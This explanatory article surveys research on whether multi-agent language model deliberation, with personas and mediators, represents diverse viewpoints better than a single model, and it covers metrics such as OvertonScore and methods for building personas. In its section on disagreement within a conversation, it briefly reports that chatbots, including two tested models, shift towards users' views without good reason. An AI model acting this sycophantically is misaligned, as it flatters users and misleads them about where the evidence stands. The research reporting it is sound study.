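# Whether multi-agent language model deliberation improves representation of diverse viewpoints

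## What is multi-agent deliberation meant to improve?

Multi-agent deliberation uses several copies of a language model, instead of one, to answer a question. Each copy works from different instructions, the copies read and comment on one another's answers, and a final step combines what they wrote. Much of the early work used the method to raise accuracy on questions with a known answer, such as school arithmetic. Newer research applies it to questions on which people reasonably disagree, such as abortion or immigration levels. The aim there is to improve representation, which means including more of the views that people actually hold in the answer.

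### Models, agents and personas

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the tokens before it, picks one, and repeats. Developers steer a chatbot with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's messages. Because each prediction depends on the text before it, changing the system prompt can change the answer to the same question.

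In most current writing about AI, an "agent" is a system that pursues goals with tools such as a web browser and needs little supervision, which is roughly the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In deliberation research, an agent is usually something simpler, a running copy of a language model that has its own instructions and can read and write messages. Several agents may share the same underlying model, called the base model. A persona is a description of a person, a role or a set of values that an agent is told to speak from. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on climate policy in which some agents had the persona of "a factory worker at a plant that employs half the town", along with a starting position for or against.

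The mediator turns the agents' contributions into one output. It can be another language model that writes a summary, or a simple rule such as a majority vote. *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2025) describes software for assembling all these parts and gives the example of a chief executive who wants to know which points in a work-from-home memo will worry staff. She could ask one model about the memo once, or she could set up a network of simulated employees, give extra weight to the groups that the policy affects most, and read a moderator's summary of their comments.

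### Why a single answer can favour some views

A language model's first training, on an enormous body of text, exposes it to writing by people who disagree about nearly everything. Developers then refine it, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. From their choices the developer fits a reward model, a scoring function that predicts which answer people will prefer, and then adjusts the language model towards high-scoring answers. The usual formula for the reward model is

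P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

where r is the score of an answer.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a case where 51% of people prefer answer A and 49% prefer B. The formula puts A's score above B's by ln(51/49), or about 0.04. A language model that only maximises the score will always give answer A, leaving the preference of the 49% unrepresented. In practice, developers also subtract a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from the model's earlier behaviour. This reduces the effect but does not restore the original split. At the optimum, the odds of A against B equal their earlier odds multiplied by (51/49)^(1/β). If the earlier odds were even, A's share is 60% when β is 0.1 and 98% when β is 0.01.

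Pooling different people's votes causes a separate problem because the reward model is trained without information about who cast them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them prefer answers about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This harms poorer students far more than it helps the majority. They prove that this kind of training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats each alternative, which doesn't measure how badly a student needs the information.

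*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) proposes fitting the model to each user instead of averaging annotators' preferences. This would help a user who wants caveats when 60% of annotators prefer directness, but it would do less for one who wants to know what other people think about abortion.

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) looked for this narrowing in real models. They compared models' answers to multiple-choice opinion questions with those of people in national surveys, before and after the refinement stage. Their distance measure is zero when the two sets of answers have identical proportions. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the distance from US respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53, and for Gemma 7B from 0.36 to 0.52. The distance rose in nearly every comparison.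 These models are small and now old, and the test measures how often a model picks each option, not what a long answer mentions. Sorensen and colleagues also acknowledge that human feedback could push models towards balanced answers to the extent that users prefer them. But long answers also omit viewpoints. In a survey reported in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), eight models each represented, on average, well under half of the viewpoints on a question.

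### Three meanings of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three possible meanings of "representing diverse views". Suppose a city is considering closing its centre to cars, and 60% of residents want the closure, 30% oppose it, and 10% want it with exemptions for disabled drivers and deliveries.

Overton pluralism is the aim that one answer sets out all the reasonable viewpoints on a question, so here the answer would describe all three positions. A viewpoint counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.

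Steerable pluralism aims for a model to faithfully adopt a viewpoint when asked. For example, a model asked to respond as a shop owner who opposes closing a street to cars should argue that owner's case without reverting to praise for pedestrian streets.

Distributional pluralism is the aim that a model give each answer as often as people in a given population do. If 60% of the population favour closure, 30% oppose it and 10% want exemptions, a hundred separate requests for an opinion should produce replies in about those proportions.

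A system can meet one of these aims and miss the others. A model that lists all three positions every time is Overton-pluralistic, but no resident talks like that, so it is useless as a stand-in for an opinion poll. A model that matches the proportions of residents' opinions exactly can still give each user a single opinion without indicating that others exist. A model that can argue any side on request may still recommend closure whenever nobody specifies a side. Sorensen and colleagues note that Overton and distributional pluralism may conflict within one model.

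The same tension appears in the choice of agents. If five personas are drawn at random from this city, the 10% who want exemptions will be missing from about 59% of panels (0.9 to the fifth power). A designer who cares about proportions has to accept these omissions or use a much larger panel. If the goal is to include every view in the answer, the designer should reserve a seat for the small group.

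Each aim also requires a judgement that no technique can remove. Somebody must decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless decision gives a fringe claim the same standing as a well-supported one. Representing views in proportion requires choosing a population to match, and the right choice is not obvious for a chatbot with users in many countries. Steering a model towards a broadly defined group risks stereotyping that group.

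### The hypothesis, and the main reason to doubt it

Most deliberation systems try to reach Overton pluralism through steerable pluralism. Each agent takes up one viewpoint, and the mediator combines these viewpoints. The hypothesis is that several agents with personas will represent more of the views on a contested question than one model does. Ashkinaze and colleagues start from the claim that the standard approach, prompting a single model, is unlikely to represent diverse viewpoints.

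Deliberation might improve the representation of diverse viewpoints for two reasons. First, separate prompts can lead a model to draw on different parts of what it knows. A model prompted to speak as a retiree on a fixed income is more likely to bring up energy bills than the price of carbon permits, though it may know plenty about both. (Variety can also come from training, as in Modular Pluralism, a system that adds separate modules for different communities.) Second, disagreement exposes omissions. An agent that reads a case for closing the city centre can object that it ignores deliveries, and the reply has to address them. In the policy debate system described in *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026), an objection must quote the argument it attacks, and an agent that leaves the objection unanswered concedes the point. The paper also points out that if nobody speaks for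 a group at the start, later stages cannot recover that group's views.

The main reason for doubt is that agents on one base model share its priors, the tendencies it acquired in training, so twenty agents may differ little from one. *TRACE* (2026) connects this to a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann, which states that people with the same prior beliefs cannot continue to disagree once their revised beliefs are common knowledge among them. If agents from a common base model approximate that situation, a debate among them approximates a single agent, and an extra agent helps only to the extent that it differs from the rest. *TRACE* describes applying the theorem about idealised people to language models as a modelling assumption. The theorem also concerns beliefs about facts, so it is an analogy when applied to contested questions.

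Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that simulated debates carry the biases of the underlying models even when the personas are explicit. This concern does not depend on the theorem. Using different base models may not fix the problem. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), mixing model families changed what agents wrote but not which option they supported. The paper recommends giving agents different information or tools instead, but does not test this.

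None of this rules out the hypothesis. A model trained on text from millions of people who disagree has learned more viewpoints than its default answer expresses, and a persona might draw out some of the others. The hypothesis depends on how far a persona moves the model's answers from that default, and whether they stay different after the agent talks with other agents.

### Four ingredients

Unlike a single model, a deliberation system uses several agents, gives them personas, lets them talk to each other, and merges their outputs. Yao (2026) points out in *More Is Not More* that developers tend to add richer personas and more elaborate interaction together, so nobody can tell which one widened the range of viewpoints. A fair test changes one component and keeps the others fixed.

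| Ingredient | What the test changes | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents | One answer or many separate answers | Base model and prompt, with no personas |
| Personas | Agents with or without personas | Number of agents, with no discussion |
| Discussion | Whether agents can read one another's text | Agents, personas and number of rounds |
| Merging | The mediator's method | The contributions that it receives |

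The amount of text can mislead, since twenty answers usually contain more opinions than one. Yao's setups produced 15, 20 and 60 responses per question, so Yao reduced the pools of opinions to equal size before counting how many distinct kinds each contained.

Time is another confounder, because an agent that rewrites its answer over ten rounds may drift even without other agents. Fadel and colleagues therefore paired every group discussion with a solo run, in which the same agents started from the same first texts but each read only its own earlier replies. This control was necessary because the agents lost some of their differences even in the solo runs.

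Changing one ingredient at a time can be misleading because the effect of one may depend on another. Yao therefore tested every level of persona detail under every form of interaction, and found that personas added many new kinds of opinion when agents answered separately but far fewer when they held a discussion. Testing personas only on isolated agents would not have revealed this difference.

### When agreement is a success, and when it is a loss

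The reason to separate the effect of having several agents from the effect of debate is clearest on questions that mostly have a correct answer. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested five agents, all using the small model Qwen2.5-7B, on seven benchmarks that included arithmetic, medical knowledge and common sense. A single agent averaged 72%, the best form of debate averaged 74%, and a majority vote over the agents' first answers, without debate, averaged 77%. Most of the benefit came from having several agents, and debate added little or did harm.

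Voting works here because it magnifies small advantages. If each of 101 independent agents has a 60% chance of giving the right answer and there is only one wrong alternative, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. That is useful for an arithmetic problem. But if each agent instead has a 60% chance of favouring closure on the question of the car-free centre, the same mechanism makes the vote favour closure just as reliably. The output then omits the view of the other 40%, even though they made no mistake. Reward maximisation has much the same effect on a 51–49 split.

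Discussion can have the same effect before any vote. When agents converge on the answer to an equation, at least some of them may have corrected an error. A contested question has no such error to correct, and Fadel and colleagues argue that a group that converges on one loses a range of positions without finding any truth. KITA AI therefore treats a failure to agree as a result worth reporting, along with the reasons behind each position.

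Disagreement can be worth preserving on factual questions as well as on questions of value. In *Deliberation and disagreement*, Landemore and Page (2015) argue that consensus is the right goal for human groups solving a problem but generally a poor one for groups making a prediction. Although a prediction eventually proves right or wrong, what they call "positive dissensus" can make the combined forecast more accurate.

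Contested questions also have factual parts. An agent speaking for shop owners might oppose the car-free centre on the grounds that sales would fall, then reasonably drop the objection when given evidence that they would not. But if it objected because some customers cannot walk far from a bus stop, the sales figures do not address the objection, and a mediator that reports agreement has left those customers out.

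## How can representation of viewpoints be measured?

Measuring representation requires a list of the viewpoints on a question and a way to test whether an answer represents each one. The available measures differ mainly in who supplies the list and who does the testing. Most score only the finished text, so they apply equally to one model's answer and to a mediator's summary of twenty agents' comments.

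### OvertonScore

Poole-Dayan and colleagues got both the list and the test from 1,208 members of the public, sampled to resemble the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. The study used 60 questions, 15 about politics and 45 about values and everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. Each person answered three questions, so each question had about 60 respondents.

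For each question, participants wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters. They then read answers from eight language models and rated each from 1 to 5 for how well it represented their perspective. Finally, they voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements that other participants had written.

An algorithm adapted from Pol.is, a platform for large online consultations, groups people with similar voting patterns, and each group counts as one viewpoint. For each question, the researchers chose the number of groups that separated people most cleanly.

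An answer covers a viewpoint if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4, which means "mostly represented". If a question has k viewpoints, and c(y) is 1 when the answer covers viewpoint y and 0 when it does not, then

coverage = (1/k) × Σ c(y).

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions, so the maximum is 1. This version gives every viewpoint the same weight, however few people hold it. A weighted version uses p(y), the share of participants who hold viewpoint y:

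weighted coverage = Σ p(y) × c(y).

One question in the study was whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights, and the votes produced six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them: the view that stricter laws would reduce violence, held by about 61% of participants, and a mixed position held by about 5%. Its coverage was therefore 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage was 0.61 + 0.05, or about 0.66. The other seven models covered none.

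The two versions can diverge sharply in either direction, as three results from the political questions show.

| Topic | Model | Viewpoints covered | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | o4-mini | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Russia as an ally | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Gay conversion therapy | Gemma 3 | 2 of 13 | 0.15 | 0.82 |

In the last row, Gemma's answer satisfied groups containing 82% of participants but still got a low unweighted score. The remaining 18% were about eleven people spread over eleven viewpoints, so only one person held each viewpoint. This fits poorly with the definition of a reasonable view as one that significant parts of the population would agree with. The weighted score is less sensitive to lone dissenters, but an answer can ignore a real minority and lose little of its score. It makes sense to read the two scores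 together.

### What the eight models scored

The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, compared with 0.17 for an answer that covered exactly one viewpoint per question. With weighted scoring, an answer that satisfied only the largest group on every question would score 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher, at 0.53. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who share a view often disagree about whether an answer represents it, which makes it hard to reach an average of 4 in a large group.

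Rankings also depended on the topic. On the political questions, o4-mini scored highest on both versions of the measure, but on the other 45 questions it had the lowest weighted score. A comparison between a single model and a group of agents could therefore give a different result on a different set of questions.

The researchers also calculated a pooled figure, which counts a viewpoint as covered if at least one of the eight models' answers covers it. The result was 0.687, or 0.768 when weighted. Nobody wrote or rated a merged answer, so the pooled figure doesn't show what score a mediator could reach by combining the eight. A participant who gave 4 to an answer supporting her side might give 3 to one with equal space for her opponents' views. The mediator might also cut the passage that led her to give the 4.

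Chance inflates the pooled figure too. If a one-person group had a 30% chance of giving any one answer a rating of at least 4, and the eight ratings were independent, at least one answer would pass 94% of the time. Real ratings are not independent, so the actual inflation is smaller. But a merged answer could beat the pooled figure by combining two answers that each represented a group only partly. The safer conclusion from 0.687 is that none of the eight models covered the remaining 31% of viewpoints.

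### Replacing the participants with a model

Repeating the survey for every new system would be slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings. For each prediction, they gave it a participant's written view and that person's ratings of the other seven answers. Its average error was 0.66 points on the five-point scale, only slightly below the 0.70 from averaging the person's other seven ratings.

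The researchers then replaced one model's human ratings with predictions, recalculated the scores, and repeated this for each of the eight models. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 with the human ranking, where 1 means an identical order. This overstates how well the judge works alone, because seven of the eight models kept their human ratings each time. The test also covered only the 15 political questions.

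A harder test is to use the published scores to rank all eight models by the judge's predictions. The correlation with the human ranking then falls to about 0.26. Much of the drop comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranks first by the judge's predictions and seventh by people's ratings; without it, the correlation is about 0.68. The human scores are close together, so small errors can change the order of the models. Even so, a small difference in score between a single model and a group of agents means little if only an automated judge has measured it.

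Judges that work from text alone have other weaknesses. *PerSpectra*, a benchmark built from online debates on 100 controversial topics, tests whether language models can count the distinct viewpoints in a discussion. The models tend to count too many, and they also misread concessions, in which a writer grants a point to the other side before arguing against it. The second error matters for judging balanced answers because they contain many concessions.

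### Checking an answer against a list of values

Value coverage is an older measure that needs no survey. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) took everyday and political situations from a dataset that pairs each one with relevant values, such as a right to free expression. It then used an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another, to count how many of the listed values appeared in an answer. The measure needs few resources and is still used, for example to report results in *VISPA* (2026), which steers a model's internal activity towards chosen values.

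Its main weakness is that a language model wrote the list of views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues call the dataset "ungrounded in real human data". An answer loses no points for omitting a view that is missing from the list. Language models with similar training may well omit the same views, in which case the measure would not detect those omissions in their answers.

Answer length can also distort this measure. A value counts if any one sentence implies it, so extra sentences can raise the score but never lower it. If each sentence had a 5% chance of matching a given value by accident, a ten-sentence answer would match it 40% of the time and a thirty-sentence answer 79% of the time. Systems that merge several agents' comments often produce more text, so they could score higher without representing anyone better. Length may also affect OvertonScore, since Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave its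 effect on people's ratings to future work.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose pairing coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people actually support. Suppose people hold six viewpoints on a question. An answer that lists only four of them has coverage of 0.67 and validity of 1. An answer that lists twelve views, five of them real, has higher coverage (0.83) but lower validity (0.42). *DOCKET* (2026) applies a similar pair of scores to machine-written comments on proposed US regulations, using real public comments as the reference. Its judge labels each pair of points "same", "related", "opposing" or "different", and only "same" counts as a match, which is stricter than accepting any sentence that implies a value.

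The list of viewpoints can also come from real discussions. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,200 Reddit threads for *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, split the comments into single claims, and grouped claims that made the same point. A model's answer scores higher the more of these groups it covers. The claims come from people, but Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and an automated matcher still does the scoring. Peer reviewers asked the researchers to validate the matcher and to show that higher scores correspond to what people perceive as pluralism. The researchers replied that a human check of the matching had left their findings intact.

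An answer can also mention a view without presenting it fairly. The sentence "some residents selfishly put parking before clean air" mentions the objection to a car-free centre, and an entailment model might count it. A resident with that objection would probably rate the answer low. Catching such cases is the main advantage of asking the people who hold a view, but their ratings don't show whether the whole answer is balanced. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their results with an earlier survey on political slant. Of the seven models in both studies, o4-mini had the highest coverage and the most perceived slant. Models with higher coverage tended to be seen as more slanted (the correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41), but seven models are too few to establish a pattern.

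### Choosing the better of two answers

A simpler test is to show someone two answers and ask which better reflects a range of views. *Modular Pluralism* put this question to five people and to GPT-4. The human judges agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The test also gives only a relative result, so the winning answer may still omit most viewpoints. And judges may not hold any of the views themselves, so they can't vouch for whether people who do would feel represented.

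Asking people which answer they prefer for themselves creates a different problem, because adding up the votes hides who is dissatisfied. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) illustrates this with six models, *a* to *f*. In one population, 60% of users rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% rank them in reverse. In another, tastes are more varied, and everyone's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*. Both populations produce identical results in every pairwise contest, so a standard leaderboard ranks the models from *a* to *f* in both. If users try the top three models, everyone in the second population will find their favourite, but 40% of users in the first will find only the three they like least.

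### Matching proportions

Coverage is the wrong measure for distributional pluralism. Researchers usually test this kind of pluralism with multiple-choice surveys, as Sorensen and colleagues did, and compare the proportions of human answers, P, with the model's proportions, Q. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), for instance, uses 2,088 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center, which yield 28,763 country-question combinations.

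The standard comparison is the Jensen–Shannon distance. It starts from the average of the two sets of proportions, M = (P + Q)/2. The divergence of P from M is

KL(P‖M) = Σ P(y) × log₂(P(y)/M(y)),

summed over the possible answers y, and KL(Q‖M) works the same way. The distance is the square root of the average of the two divergences. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for sets with no answer in common. Some papers report the figure before taking the square root, which is smaller, so Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state which one they use.

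In the city where 60% of residents want a car-free centre, 30% oppose it and 10% want exemptions, a model that always supports a car-free centre is at a distance of 0.49. A model that supports it 70% of the time, opposes it 30% of the time and never suggests exemptions is at 0.23, and so is a model that gives the three answers 35%, 40% and 25% of the time. These last two models have the same distance even though the first omits a minority view and the second makes the residents' leading view only its second most common answer.

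The distance can even be zero while a model gets every group wrong. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one of which prefers option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still gives option A half the time overall, matching the whole population. In a system built from personas, this would mean that the personas misrepresent the people they stand for even though their combined answers match the population's.

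*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) extends the comparison to free text by grouping book reviews by the combination of topics they discuss, then calculating coverage and Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares equal numbers of model and human reviews, so a model cannot score well just by writing more. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) uses no predefined groups and compares model outputs with individual people's responses.

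### Who decides which views are reasonable?

OvertonScore lets the survey's participants, rather than the developer, decide which views belong on the list. A view is included if someone in the sample holds it and votes accordingly, so the list depends heavily on who is sampled. A US sample may miss views that are common elsewhere. In the car-free city example, a survey of residents would miss the view of a nurse who commutes from a village without a bus.

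Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, object to using a list of viewpoints. They argue that nobody can set its boundaries without asking "reasonable for whom?", that it goes out of date as debates change, and that it separates opinions from the social positions that produce them. For example, a hospital clinician and an administrator have different duties and rely on different evidence, so listing only their conclusions leaves out much of their disagreement. Ratto and colleagues would instead represent roles and state each role's authority and obligations. They accept that somebody must still choose the roles, and call this "a governance decision". They would also deny harmful perspectives equal standing and treat them as risks to address. Their proposal makes these choices easier to inspect, but it can still leave people out, as a list can.

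*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) proposes that people affected by a system should be able to challenge its categories and metrics, and that the developer's responses should be recorded. For coverage scores, Wu and Bodhwani suggest recording who proposed each viewpoint, who judged it defensible and who disagreed. Researchers could then calculate coverage separately for each group's own list. None of the coverage studies that met their review's criteria had done this for countries or for subgroups within a population. A single average can therefore seem good even if the answers consistently leave out views that one group considers reasonable.

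### Disagreement within a conversation

A deeper objection is that pluralism depends on how a system handles disagreement with its user, which a score for one finished text cannot measure. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) starts from sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. Suppose a chatbot agrees with both supporters and opponents of the car-free centre. Its answers would together contain both views, but no user would encounter a serious objection to their own.

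They argue that a pluralistic system should say where a view is partial, point out conflicts between values, and change its position only for a reason. Their Pluralistic Repair Score is meant to distinguish changes made for a reason from changes made only because the user insisted. In a small test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both models shifted towards the user's view and scored poorly on the quality of their revisions. The researchers acknowledge that the score is open to a similar dispute about reasonableness, because somebody must decide what counts as a good reason.

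Mundada and colleagues found that models covered fewer of the crowd's views once a user revealed a belief, so coverage scores can detect part of the problem if researchers add a user's opinion to the prompt. But these scores don't show why a position changed. When agents deliberate, one may drop an objection because it met a good argument or because the other agents kept repeating themselves. Researchers who study the exchange itself therefore use other measures, such as stance entropy, which reflects how evenly agents are spread across positions, and the Deliberative Reason Index, which tests whether participants who agree on the considerations also agree on what to do.

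## How are personas assigned, and how faithful are they?

A persona in a deliberation system can make an agent differ from the other agents, and it can make the agent resemble people who hold a particular view. A set of personas can achieve either without the other. For example, five invented characters meant to represent a city may disagree about everything and still resemble nobody who lives there. Five accurate portraits of similar residents would leave most of the city's residents unrepresented.

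Designers write personas in four main ways. The table orders them by how much human data they use and gives an example of each for the car-free centre question.

| Method | Human data | Sample instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Free invention | None | Invent five people with a stake in closing the centre to cars. Each should add something that the earlier ones lack. |
| Demographic label | The name of a group | Answer as an older woman who lives in this city. |
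| Survey profile | One respondent's recorded answers | You are a 63-year-old woman from the northern suburbs. You left school at 18, lean conservative and drive to work. Answer as this person would. |
| Value profile | Many people's ratings of arguments about the closure | You care more about access for people who cannot walk far than about cleaner air. You would accept a closure with permits for disabled drivers, but you worry that the permits would be hard to get. |

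### Invented characters and group labels

A language model can write all the personas for a debate. *MALLM* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) describes software for building debates in which the model writes them one after another, so that each complements the rest. The personas can be experts suited to the task, such as a chef for a cooking question, or characters who differ on five standard personality traits, including extraversion and openness. Generating personas this way requires no data and works for any question.

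The drawback of model-invented personas is that they come from the same kind of model whose defaults the designer is trying to escape. *The Personality Trap* (2026) gave several models the responses to a personality test and asked them to invent people to match. The invented people tended to be agnostic, and none was Muslim or Jewish. Most models' personas were politically centrist or progressive, although 43% of those from one small Llama model were conservative. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may have different gaps. A designer who looks only at the invented personas may not notice which groups are missing.

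With demographic labels, the designer at least decides which groups appear. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) told models to speak from the perspective of, for example, a Black woman or a person with impaired vision living in America. Such a label contains nothing about what these people think, so the model has to supply their opinions from whatever it has learned about the group.

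### Profiles built from people's answers

A survey profile starts with a real respondent. The Plurals software can draw respondents from the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of surveys of US voters, and turn their recorded demographics, attitudes and habits into personas. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) built similar profiles from another US survey, using age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. Sampling whole respondents preserves combinations of traits that a designer might not think of, such as a rural conservative with a doctorate.

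Richer profiles draw on what a person has said before. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), GPT-5.4 turned a respondent's earlier survey answers into a profile covering worldview, reasoning style, tolerance for uncertainty and other traits. It was instructed to find tendencies that would carry over to new questions rather than summarise the answers.

A value profile describes a position that several people share. The most fully documented procedure for writing one comes from *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026), which starts from citizens' assemblies, where members of the public meet to discuss a policy. Before their discussions, participants had rated statements about the topic. A clustering algorithm sorted the participants into five groups with similar ratings. For each group, Flechtner selected the five statements on which its average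 rating differed most from everyone else's, in standard deviations. A language model then wrote a profile of at least 140 words explaining those positions, the trade-offs the holder would accept and what might still worry them. The profile could not mention age, job or any other demographic detail.

A second model checked each profile by reading it without seeing the five chosen statements, then picking the five best matches from the full list. A profile passed if at least three of the model's picks were among the original five and had the right direction (for or against). All 15 profiles, which covered three topics, eventually passed, after about six attempts each on average. One profile, on Swiss health care, describes someone who favours contributions based on income and strict control of drug prices, accepts longer waits for non-urgent treatment, and fears that bureaucracy will create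 new inefficiencies.

This check shows that another model can recover the positions from the text, but not that people in the group would recognise themselves in it. The profiles also concentrate on what distinguishes each group and leave out what it shares with the others, which may be why agents with these personas started further apart than people do. Their average distance on the survey was 27.7, compared with 18.8 in human assemblies and about 7.5 for agents without personas.

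Each group also received one agent, whatever its size. On Australian energy policy, the five groups had 14, 10, 2, 2 and 1 members, so a single participant's position got a fifth of the agents. That is reasonable for Overton pluralism, but it would badly distort the results if the goal were to match the proportions of views among participants.

### Choosing the most different personas

A designer with a large pool of personas still has to decide which ones to use together. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) looked for teams whose members differed as much as possible. They searched every possible team of three (19,600 combinations), five or seven from a pool of 50 unconventional reasoning styles, such as that of a Zen master who speaks in riddles.

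To compare personas, they gave a model a sentence of the form "You are a Zen master" and recorded its internal activity as a vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow in space. The similarity of two personas is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarities form a square matrix S with ones on its diagonal, and the team's score is the determinant of S. For three personas with pairwise similarities a, b and c,

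D = 1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c².

Geometrically, D is the square of the volume of the box that the three arrows span. If two arrows nearly coincide, the box is almost flat and D is close to zero, however different the third persona is. D therefore penalises redundancy that an average would hide. For example, a team in which every pair has a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.5, while a team with two near copies (similarity 0.95) and one outsider (0.1 to each) scores only about 0.10, even though its average similarity is lower.

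Ferreira and colleagues tested the chosen teams in debates on questions with known answers, using 23 small open models. Personas generally lowered accuracy. On common-sense questions, choosing personas that differed from each other reduced this loss but did not eliminate it. Debates between three agents averaged 78.3% without personas and 73.9% with the three most different personas. With the three most similar personas, accuracy was 7.3 percentage points lower than without personas.

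More important for representation, the most diverse teams did not disagree more in their first answers. Within a given model and task, the correlation between a team's diversity rank and its initial disagreement was −0.01. The determinant measures only how differently the model encodes the descriptions. Speaking style has little bearing on the answer to a multiple-choice question, so the result might differ for personas with opposing values answering a contested question. Even so, a designer should check that the agents' answers vary, not just their instructions.

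Personas can also be based on real people selected for their differences. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) starts with 959 US respondents who completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, then selects 152 with maximally divergent profiles, eight for each value. Each of these profiles belongs to a real person, but the selection deliberately favours unusual people over typical ones.

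### Fitting a set of personas to a survey

*Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) looks for a weighted mixture of agents whose combined answers match a population's, instead of matching individual agents to individual people. The method has two stages, and only the second uses human answers.

In the first stage, a model writes up to 300 personas from a bank of attributes such as political ideology and cognitive biases. The agents answer survey questions, and the software measures how varied their answers to each question are. If a share p(k) of the agents chooses option k out of K options, the measure is

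H = −Σ p(k) × log₂ p(k) / log₂ K.

This entropy is 0 when all agents choose the same option and 1 when they split evenly. The software writes more personas using the kinds of attributes that produce varied answers, and looks for new attributes on questions where nearly all the agents agree. At this stage, it is not yet designed to imitate real people. If residents split 60–30–10 over the car-free centre, their entropy would be 0.82, but the software would still favour a more even split among its agents.

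The second stage gives each agent j a weight w(j). The weights minimise

Σ (r(i,k) − Σ w(j) × d(j,i,k))² + α × Σ |w(j)|,

where r(i,k) is the share of people who chose option k on question i, and d(j,i,k) is 1 if agent j chose it and 0 otherwise. The first part is the squared gap between the human and simulated proportions. The second part, controlled by α, drives many weights to zero and leaves a small set of agents. If too many of the agents favour the closure, for example, the fit can give the opponents more weight.

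Wang, Khoo and Wang tested the method on 14 US surveys by predicting answers to questions not used in the fitting. The mean squared error was 0.014, compared with 0.025 for personas that a model invented freely and 0.029 for personas based on census data, or typical errors of about 12, 16 and 17 percentage points in the share choosing an option. All three pools went through the same fitting stage, so the improvement came from a better pool. Fitting the weights also helped. On one survey, replacing the fitted weights with a simple average raised the error from 0.009 to 0.033, or from about 9 points to 18.

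An experiment with Hong Kong shows how little the agents need to resemble particular people. A pool written for the United States, with its weights refitted to Hong Kong answers, had a lower overall error than a pool written for Hong Kong. The Hong Kong pool did better more often on questions where the two populations differ most and local views are easiest to miss.

These results concern multiple-choice totals, and many different mixtures of agents can produce the same total, so an agent with a large weight may reason like nobody in the population. A weight of 3% can also scale an agent's vote, but there is no obvious way to apply it to a discussion.

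### Book reviews: many topics, few perspectives

Free text is a harder test because a persona has to affect what the model writes about as well as which option it chooses. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* compares Goodreads reviews of 100 books with reviews by five language models. The models wrote reviews from a plain prompt, from the same prompt with more randomness, and from a fixed set of personas, with one review per persona for each book.

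For each book, the researchers split 1,000 human reviews into sentences and grouped similar sentences into topics. They then sorted the reviews into five groups, called perspectives, based on their mix of topics. For example, one reviewer might dwell on the plot and another on how the ending felt. The table gives the share of human topics and perspectives that appeared at least once in the models' reviews.

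| Model | Topics, plain prompt | Topics, personas | Perspectives, plain prompt | Perspectives, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 72% | 98% | 29% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 92% | 32% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41% | 66% | 36% | 50% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% | 69% | 38% | 44% |
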